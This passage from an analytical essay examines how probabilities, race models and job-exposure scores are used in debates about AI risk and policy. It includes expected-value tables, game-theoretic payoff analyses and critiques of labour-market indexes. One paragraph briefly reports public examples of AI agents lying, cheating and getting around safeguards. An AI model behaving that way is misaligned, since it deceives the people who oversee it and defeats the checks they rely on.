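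Critics have focused mostly on how the figures benefit the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race at the time, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. Ronacher thinks talk of extreme danger leads to a world where a very few American companies decide who may use AI and how. Shendruk adds that fear of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does. A public database lists more than 1,600 incidents, including a scam that used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

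A company can benefit from a warning that its staff sincerely believe, so these benefits don't prove bad faith. Telling investors that the product may kill everyone, and that nobody has a plan to prevent it, is also unlikely to help sell shares. Actions that go against a company's commercial interests are better evidence of sincerity than percentages are. OpenAI's decision to delay its share sale may be one example, although companies delay for many reasons. Another would be slowing down before any law requires it, as Sacks challenged the companies to do.

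In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern it. This is a sensible correction to p(doom). It is also a good argument for having a careful company at the front, though Karpf disputes that Anthropic is that company.

### Eight million expected lives

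People also use probabilities to justify spending money and effort on safety research. In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Timothy Gowers, an earlier medallist, to join its advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he accepted because the stakes were high and he did not know how worried he ought to be. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

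To reach that figure, multiply the reduction in probability by the number of people alive, about 8.3 billion:

0.001 × 8,300,000,000 = 8,300,000

The eight million lives saved are an average over possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the institute's work makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it saves everyone. The 0.1% must also mean 0.1 percentage points, for example a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of its size would lower it only to 9.99%.

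Suppose the institute's work costs $100 million. The table shows how much depends on its effect.

| Assumed effect of the work | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points | 8.3 million | $12 |
| Has a 60% chance of doing that and a 40% chance of raising the risk by as much | 1.7 million | $60 |
| Cuts a 10% risk by a thousandth of its size | 830,000 | $120 |
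| Cuts a 0.38% risk by a thousandth of its size | 32,000 | $3,200 |
| Cuts the risk by one in a billion | 8 | $12 million |

The work would be extremely good value at $12 per life saved and poor value at $12 million. Officials use the same multiplication to decide whether a crash barrier is worth building, but they can count deaths on roads with and without barriers. Nobody can observe whether a theorem has lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points or by one in a billion. The second row matters too, because safety research might backfire, for instance by making companies confident enough to build something dangerous. If helping and backfiring were equally likely and equally large, the expected benefit would be zero.

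Narayanan and Kapoor object to the method more generally. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because the reward would be infinite. Some people think extinction is almost infinitely bad, because it would prevent the lives of everyone who might ever be born. On that view, the smallest reduction in risk outweighs any other goal. Even counting only people alive today, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Governments that took this number literally would have to consider stopping AI development altogether, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would be very unwise on so little evidence.

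Much of this criticism does not apply to Gowers's example. He counts only people who are alive now, and a reduction of one in a thousand is small but not absurdly so. His conclusion is modest, since he wants some mathematicians to work on the problem and does not present the 0.1% as a measurement. Tsimerman risked mainly his own career, whereas a government that acts on such a calculation imposes the burdens on people who may not believe the number.

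### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument against using these numbers in policy is about political legitimacy. An official who restricts people's freedom because of a forecast owes them an explanation, unlike someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby, whom they can ignore. The official can get that explanation only from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and run. Open models have real benefits, and a ban would mainly hurt the people who use them, such as Ronacher, who thinks that open models make AI safer. Telling him that a researcher at Anthropic thinks the risk is over 10% would not adequately explain the ban.

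The argument does not cover private decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies may find forecasts useful, and they do not object to academic forecasting. They also want governments to address the risk, provided that the policies help even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty counts against permitting development as well as against restricting it. The reply is stronger than it first looks, because a government that allows companies to build superintelligence is also making a choice that can harm other people. Nobody can opt out of a world that contains superintelligence the way passengers who distrust Boeing can stay at home. The companies are going ahead because they believe that they can manage the danger or that a rival would manage it worse, and reasonable people can reject those beliefs too. This was part of Coxon's complaint.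 If the public deserves reasons before the state restricts a developer, it also deserves them before a developer exposes it to a serious risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that liberal states normally treat freedom as the default and make those who would restrict it prove their case. But there are exceptions, such as nuclear power, where a company must show that a station is safe before opening it. The underlying disagreement is therefore about whether advanced AI is more like ordinary software or more like a reactor, and a p(doom) that half the audience rejects won't settle it.

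Planned Obsolescence, a blog by someone much more worried about AI, accepts much of the argument. Courts exclude rumours even when they are informative, and science is slow to accept claims for similar reasons. Relaxing these standards for policy would be more likely to produce bans on vaccines than thoughtful AI laws. But strict standards also cause delay. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause. The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came 94 years later, and there may not be that much time to respond to AI.

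The blog gives an example of how quickly the evidence goes out of date. In a randomised trial, METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, the design failed because participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. The author still hopes that scientists can agree on enough facts in time to support serious technical standards, because there are now thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards.

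Such examples meet the demand for public reasons much better than a percentage does. A sceptic can read the logs of a break-in, ask whether a better password would have stopped it, and dispute what it implies about more capable systems, but she can do very little with ">10%". The evidence also supports some policies more easily than others. Giving outside evaluators a desk and a laptop costs a company little, and would be sensible whether the risk of extinction is 10% or 0.1%, because they might catch the next hack. A ban on superintelligence would mean giving up possible cures for many diseases, so its supporters need to show that the danger is large, and they can't do that by quoting one another's estimates.

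## What race models assume and recommend

AI companies often defend going ahead by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. A race model represents this claim as a game. The modeller decides who the players are and what each can do, and gives each player a payoff for every outcome, a number for how much they want it. She then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. If some choices can cause a disaster, she can also calculate how likely a disaster is in equilibrium.

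### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

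Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader keeps its safety at s, the second team can stay behind and expect a payoff of s(1 − e). It can also cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, win the race and expect almost s − Δ. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore keeps its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity.

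With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team's expected payoff would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from cutting corners and winning. If enmity falls to 0.25 with no improvement in anyone's technology, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8, which reduces the chance of disaster to 20%.

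The paper's most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. Its formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are random numbers within a given range.

| What the teams know | Capabilities from 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 | Capabilities from 0 to 2, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 33% |
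| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

Teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capability have no special reason to cut safety, which in both of these examples gains them no more than it risks. A team that knows it is weak has much more to gain from cutting safety, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. In this model, teams without this knowledge are never in more danger than teams with it. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or to know their rivals' as well depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters.

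Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust between teams, merging them, and favouring kinds of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. They also consider encouraging teams to keep their progress secret, though they recognise that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

### What the modeller decides first

All of this advice depends on the assumptions behind the calculation. The only players are the teams, so no government, voter or inspector can change the rules. One team always builds the AI, even if every team chooses total safety. Each unit of safety slows a team by one unit, although in practice a company might win customers by making its systems more reliable. The teams also choose only once, so they cannot respond when a rival speeds up.

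The inputs have no obvious real-world counterpart either. A lead of 0.2 means that the leader can be 20 percentage points safer than its rival and still tie. Nobody knows how to measure that for OpenAI and Google, or how to tell whether their enmity is 0.25 or 0.5, so the 60% is correct for the model's two imaginary teams but can't be applied to these companies.

### Games in which nobody has to build

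People who oppose a pause often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, disputes this by allowing both sides to stop. Suppose each side values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at −1, doom at −9 and neither side building at 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

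| What happens | Your payoff if the winner's AI has a 5% chance of causing doom | Your payoff if the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Only your rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |

If the chance of doom is 5%, you do better by building whether or not your rival builds, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, you do better by building only if your rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint is stable in a stag hunt because neither side gains by breaking it, but a race is stable too. The game changes when the chance of doom passes W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. Here W is 1 and D is 9, so the threshold is 10%.

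Two people who accept the same model can therefore give opposite advice because one puts p(doom) at 9% and the other at 11%. They can also disagree about the payoffs. One reader of the post objected that a leader might value winning far more than the model assumes, since superintelligence could save him from ageing and death. If winning is as good as doom is bad, a mutual pause is stable only if the chance of doom exceeds 50%.

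Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed game to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Each of two states chooses either to pause, which carries no risk, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of losing control if it wins. Unlike in the 2013 model, the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of a safe victory. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A state should pause while its rival races only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad.

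The 15% comes partly from surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite a finding that between 38% and 51.4% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as extinction, and an older survey's figure of 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk when a state races. If we replace 15% with 5%, the two thresholds become 2.9 and 5.2. A mutual pause then requires a greater fear of catastrophe, while pausing alone requires less, because in this model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

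The model's term "moratorium" is also slightly misleading. When both states pause, one of them still wins the race, but with no chance of losing control. Part of the case for pausing therefore comes from the assumption that a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives similar advice but starts from the premises of the case for racing. It accepts that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. It argues that a race would then risk war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy, so states that want to survive should cooperate if they can trust each other.

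*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first game, cooperation produces the most growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Adding new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks.

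### Whether danger slows a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race will not slow down as the possible disaster gets worse, because everyone suffers the disaster no matter who causes it.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose winning is worth 100, coming second is worth nothing, and whoever deploys an AI first has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each company loses 1,000. A company that deploys first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Deploying is better by 80, and the difference would be the same if each company lost a million in a disaster. Tan calls the conditions in which companies deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

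But if the rival would also wait, waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth −120. The harm from a disaster cancels out only because the rival deploys anyway. Tan contrasts this model, where the players are already racing, with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where they choose before the race begins. Tan says cooperation can be stable in that model if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. So whether a government should expect fear to restrain its rival depends on whether the race has started, which it can't determine from the payoffs.

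Tan expects that even a serious AI accident would not stop the race, and recommends changing the payoffs instead. Developers could be made liable for the harm they cause, or agree to share the winner's prize. Tan argues that the threat of liability could discourage unsafe deployment even though no court could collect damages after human extinction.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap among companies. Above a certain number of competitors, firms race even though they expect success to do more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' public policy school, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether it took part or not, so it may as well try to win. Their recommendations include fewer firms, credible promises to slow down and a cautious public project. Giving each firm more computing power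 always brings powerful AI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make the result safer.

This offers another explanation of why the company heads called for a slowdown in September 2026. A firm might sincerely fear disaster, profit from racing and still want a rule that binds everyone. Its support for the rule need not be either public-spirited or an attempt to capture the regulator.

### Secrecy, inspection and common rules

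The 2013 advice about secrecy also changes once firms can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate, g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only when the most advanced AI is ahead of safety, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

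If the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, the results are:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level with safety cannot keep to its pace permanently.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but a permanent race is not.

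With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Contrary to Tan's result, greater danger makes restraint easier here, because a firm that slows down can give its rival a reason to slow down too.

Restraint works only if the firms can see each other's progress. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. In the middle case, restraint then breaks down if L is too long. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about models that companies have built but not released, for example through outside evaluators. Teams in the 2013 model learn from information only how tempting it is to cut corners, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to punish cheating, which makes cheating less attractive.

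Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts more weight on a common speed limit. In the model, three laboratories divide their computing power between research and customers while AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human scientists. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they all follow the rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. If only one laboratory slowed down, the risk would fall only to 57%, because the others would keep going at a somewhat lower speed.

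Gan writes that these figures "are not estimates" of any laboratory's abilities or of the real danger. The 75% and the 18 months are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and adjusts how much an early finish improves their chances until the model matches that assumption. If the risk is below about 11.8% and the other assumptions are unchanged, no adjustment produces a match. AI researchers' median answers are lower, at 5% to 10%, but Gan reasonably replies that a race at full speed should be more dangerous than the average future they had in mind.

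Laboratories in Gan's model rush both because they want the prize and because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. How much of the extra risk each cause explains depends on the order in which Gan removes them. The prize motive accounts for 91% of the extra risk if Gan removes it first, but 39% if Gan removes it second.

In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because it leaves each laboratory free to choose its speed. But Gan counts audits only as more or better safety research, in a model where companies cannot react to what inspectors find. Companies can react in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which suggests that audits could also help by revealing that a rival has sped up. Companies would have to learn the results,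 though, and Gan notes that the accord does not require anyone to publish them.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow down if they all published every discovery immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. Real publication is slower and less complete, and foreign rivals would read it too.

### A calculator with the answer built in

Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* makes a much cruder case for openness. The web page promotes *If Nobody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, a book against pausing AI whose title reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Visitors can change the calculator's values with sliders. The defaults, which come from the AI model Grok 4.2, give a 99.87% chance of doom from all causes if governments pause AI and 17.60% if development stays open.

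Most of the difference comes from unaligned AI. The page assumes that a pause would drive 12 laboratories into secrecy and that every one of them must succeed. Each has a 38% chance of causing doom, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.62¹² = 99.7%

The open case has 24 open laboratories and 6 secret ones, each with an 8% chance of causing doom, but only one open laboratory has to succeed. The page gives a risk of 9.7%. We get the same figure if we assume that the laboratories finish in random order and the danger ends as soon as an open one succeeds. We can use this rule to separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the individual risks.

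| Rule | Each laboratory has a 38% risk | Each laboratory has an 8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pause: all 12 secret laboratories must succeed | 99.7% | 63% |
| Open development: the danger ends with the first open success | 43% | 9.7% |

The pause would look far worse even if secrecy made no laboratory more dangerous. The calculation for the pause also treats the 12 laboratories as independent, which gives a combined risk of 99.7%. If they all face the same unsolved problem and succeed or fail together, the combined risk is 38%. Engineers also assumed independence when they multiplied the failure rates of reactor pumps, but ignoring a common cause made their reactors look too safe.

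A visitor can set the slider to one laboratory still running during a pause, but the page then shows a warning that fewer than 10 is "very unrealistic". The page also adds 12 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war in the pause scenario, to account for airstrikes on data centres that break the rules. No slider lets a visitor say that one secret laboratory's success could protect everyone, or that an open laboratory's success might not, so the sliders are less neutral than they appear.

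### How race talk becomes policy

Models with two stable outcomes help explain why talk of a race can be dangerous in itself. In the LessWrong game with a 20% chance of doom, a government should pause if it expects its rival to pause, but build if it thinks its rival is more than about 56% likely to build. A speech that raises this estimate from 50% to 60% can therefore start a race without changing anyone's technology or interests.

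Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early warning of this kind in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of a real race from those of the race narrative, and feared that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict would become more likely. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a recent collection of Cambridge essays with a similar message, that the race narrative can narrow political choices and become self-fulfilling even if it is inaccurate.

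In Washington, people have used the story of an AI race with China to justify a wide range of policies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it from 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Defence contractors used the same argument to seek military spending on AI. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, including in its arguments for data centres and looser copyright rules.

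Officials have used the same race to justify opposite policies, without relying on a computed probability of disaster. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to keep China from reaching human-level AI first. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued that America would win if Chinese systems ran on American chips.

It is uncertain whether China is running the same race. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy concentrates on using AI across the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence. But China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of several Chinese companies want to build it. Roussel and colleagues cite the example, from an American think tank, of Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous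 fiction", helped write the research behind Transformer's article, so the article does not independently support his earlier warning.

There is some sign of the effect he feared. In 2025 the American government published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. One remark cannot show that the plan changed Chinese policy, but it describes how talk of a race could help cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who cannot accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

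Advocates of agreements use race reasoning too. They accept that a company or country has little reason to stop alone, and conclude that stopping requires verification or a common rule. People who argue for speed start from the same premise but assume the rival's choice is fixed. It is therefore useful to ask anyone who says "we have no choice" what the rival would do if it could be sure that we had stopped.

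### Arguments with arithmetic

Modellers have a good defence against the charge that their games leave out too much, because they disclose their omissions and assumptions. Roussel and colleagues say that every model trades realism for simplicity, and list what theirs omits, including domestic politics, other countries and rivals who continue after losing. They also publish their payoffs and formulas, so a critic can change an assumed 15% to 5% and see how the results change, which isn't possible with a newspaper advertisement saying that America must win.

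Two of the authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until people can build it safely, so stating their assumptions explicitly doesn't make them neutral. But their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, which a reader who distrusts them can still check.

A model can refute a sweeping claim without measuring anything. The claim that racing is always in a state's interest is false if there is one consistent game, with reasonable payoffs, in which racing isn't in its interest. Such a game doesn't show whether the United States and China are in that situation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, advises readers to consider only the order of the payoffs in its tables, not the numbers. The order is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt when each outcome is certain. When outcomes are gambles,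 the sizes of the payoffs also matter, as the 10% boundary shows.

Researchers could measure some of these models' inputs, such as how long companies keep new systems private or how much computing power they use for research. They have no comparable way to measure enmity or how much worse a president considers extinction than defeat. Until they do, the computed levels of danger only illustrate an argument, and it would be a mistake to quote one as the risk of an AI race.

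Porter's account covers only part of this work. Two people who put the same inputs into Gan's equations will get the same answer, so the calculation is closer to mechanical objectivity than a survey in which each expert reaches a percentage in her own way. But the modellers mostly volunteered their models to win or clarify an argument, as Deringer's pamphleteers did with their figures, and no rival agency was challenging them. When the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation calculated the benefits of the same dam differently, officials pushed them towards uniform methods. Nobody has the authority to settle whether the AI race has already begun or whether a pause would hold, so modellers can keep choosing different games and giving governments opposite advice.

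## How exposure scores turn jobs into numbers

Exposure scores concern economic disruption, not extinction. They matter in the argument about AI's dangers because politicians and journalists often read them as forecasts of mass job loss, and because they are calculated by stricter rules than the argument's other numbers. A researcher who scores jobs can start from a list of tasks that the American government publishes and follow a written procedure to reach a percentage, whereas the designer of an AI race model has to invent a value for the enmity between two developers.

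### From a list of tasks to a percentage

The list comes from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes what people in each occupation do. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Raters put each task into one of three classes:

- Unexposed: a language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
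- Directly exposed: a person using ChatGPT or something similar could do the task at least twice as fast and just as well.
- Exposed with added software: a chatbot alone would not halve the time, but software that developers could build on top of it would.

"Just as well" means that the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped with the work. The researchers call the 50% cut-off "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because it was easy for raters to interpret.

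Each task then gets a value x, which is 1 for direct exposure, 0 for no exposure and something in between for tasks that need added software. Each task also has a weight w, and an occupation's weights add up to one. The occupation's score is the weighted average:

Score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Take an occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, of which 4 are directly exposed, 8 need added software and 8 are unexposed.

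| How much software-dependent tasks count | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4/20 | 20% |
| Half | (4 + 0.5 × 8)/20 | 40% |
| Fully | (4 + 8)/20 | 60% |

Eloundou and colleagues publish all three versions and mostly use the middle one. They also give an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental tasks. Suppose 10 of the 20 tasks are core, including all 4 directly exposed tasks and 6 of the 8 that need software. The total weight is then 30, and the middle score becomes (2 × 4 + 0.5 × (2 × 6 + 2))/30, or 50%. The weighting alone makes the occupation count as one with at least half of its tasks exposed.

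### Who rated the tasks

Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. They labelled many tasks themselves and recruited people experienced in reviewing the company's models. These raters knew language models well but had little experience of most of the occupations, and they usually could not see which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies to both a casino cashier, who serves customers in person, and an online merchant, who needs only a computer. An early version of GPT-4 then rated every task under slightly different instructions.

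People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks when judging whether a chatbot alone could halve the time a task takes. But people said yes for about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 for about 14%, so two raters choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time (0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86). The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22.

When software-dependent tasks counted fully, the raters agreed 82.1% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. So they agreed fairly well about which tasks language models might one day speed up, but poorly about which ones a chatbot could already speed up by itself.

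The paper's headline results date from early 2023 and are no longer current. It estimated that 19% of American workers had at least half of their tasks exposed, and that about 80% had at least 10% exposed. Both figures use the middle weighting. Based on the human ratings, the 19% would fall to 3% if only direct exposure counted and rise to 49% if software-dependent tasks counted fully.

### The weight on unbuilt software

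In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) measured how much exposure estimates depend on that weighting. They had seven open AI models rate the same kinds of tasks again, with news articles, research abstracts and facts about working conditions to consult. They then counted the American workers in occupations that scored above 50%.

| Weight on software-dependent tasks | GPT-4's 2023 ratings (millions of workers) | Seven newer models (millions of workers) |
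|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The same task ratings can yield a count of 5.5 million exposed workers or 74.1 million, depending on how much weight an analyst gives to software that hasn't been built yet. That weight also determines whether the count has risen or fallen since 2023. The newer models' ratings produce a higher count than GPT-4's if unbuilt software is weighted at half or less, and a lower count if it is weighted at three-quarters or more.

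Mouchel and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the weight "a choice that no data can settle", because somebody could check how much of the software that raters imagined in 2023 now exists. But data cannot determine how much a tool that nobody has built should count today. A ministry planning next year's retraining courses might reasonably give such a tool no weight, while one designing a school curriculum might count it in full. The final percentage doesn't show the weight, just as the Corps of Engineers' ratios don't show the interest rate.

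### Rival indexes

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built an older index from abilities rather than tasks. They mapped documented AI capabilities to the human abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation, according to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026). An occupation scores high if it depends heavily on abilities that AI also has. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between this index and a score of exposure to language models, despite their different methods.

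The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, relied more on human judgement. Its revised 2025 index drew on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments, according to Harrington in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. International experts discussed the scores over several rounds, and the researchers used the results to develop an AI assistant that predicts scores for an international list of occupations, according to Aix-Marseille University's summary. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that about 25% of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed of four groups.

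This 3.3% is far below the 80% from *GPTs are GPTs*, but *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of scores, which means that the two indexes rank occupations in nearly the same order. The number of workers counted as exposed, which is what politicians mostly quote, is the least stable part because it depends on where each index sets its cutoffs and whose workers it counts.

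In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure based on how people use its model Claude. A task counts towards "observed exposure" only if it is feasible according to the 2023 ratings and enough people use Claude for it at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a worker gets half. In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings implied that language models could speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was only 33%. About 30% of American workers had no observed exposure, among them cooks, bartenders and dishwashers.

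Usage data show that somebody already finds AI worth using, which a rater's opinion cannot. But the data cover only one company's customers, and a task rated unexposed in 2023 scores zero however often people now use Claude for it. When Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their scores to match Claude usage, the share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in occupations scoring above 50% fell from 4.7% under the 2023 ratings to 0.5%, while the share of the highest-paid fifth rose from 34.2% to 38.4%. A retraining programme that used the adjusted scores would spend more of its money on well-paid people, partly because they use Claude.

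### When another model does the rating

A fixed rule should give the same answer whoever applies it. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested this by giving the 2023 rubric and the same tasks to three newer models. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* summarises the results. Depending on the model, AI could affect between 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks, and between 3% and 51% of occupations were at high risk. For economists, GPT-4's score was 10%, GPT-5's was just over 50% and Claude's was 80%, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*

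Progress in AI might explain why newer models give higher scores, but it can't explain why models of about the same age give different scores. Yin and colleagues also consider the method circular, because it uses AI models to rate how exposed jobs are to AI.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) found much closer agreement. Using a different rubric, three 2026 models gave 17,951 tasks average scores of 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6, and each model's scores had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the 2023 scores. Without the tasks that the models had ruled out as physical, though, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Much of the agreement seems to come from the easy distinction between desk work and physical work. Mouchel and colleagues found something similar among tasks that GPT-4 had called feasible in 2023. Given one task for which people now use Claude and one for which they don't, GPT-4's ratings placed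 the first higher only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Governments can use exposure scores to tell that paralegals are more exposed than roofers, but they probably knew that already. The scores are much less dependable for judging whether paralegals are more exposed than accountants. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, Yin advises researchers to publish a range across several methods, and governments not to base retraining or education plans on one model's estimate.

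### What has happened to employment

Researchers can test exposure scores against payrolls, which they can't do with forecasts of extinction. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and divided occupations into fifths using the 2023 scores.

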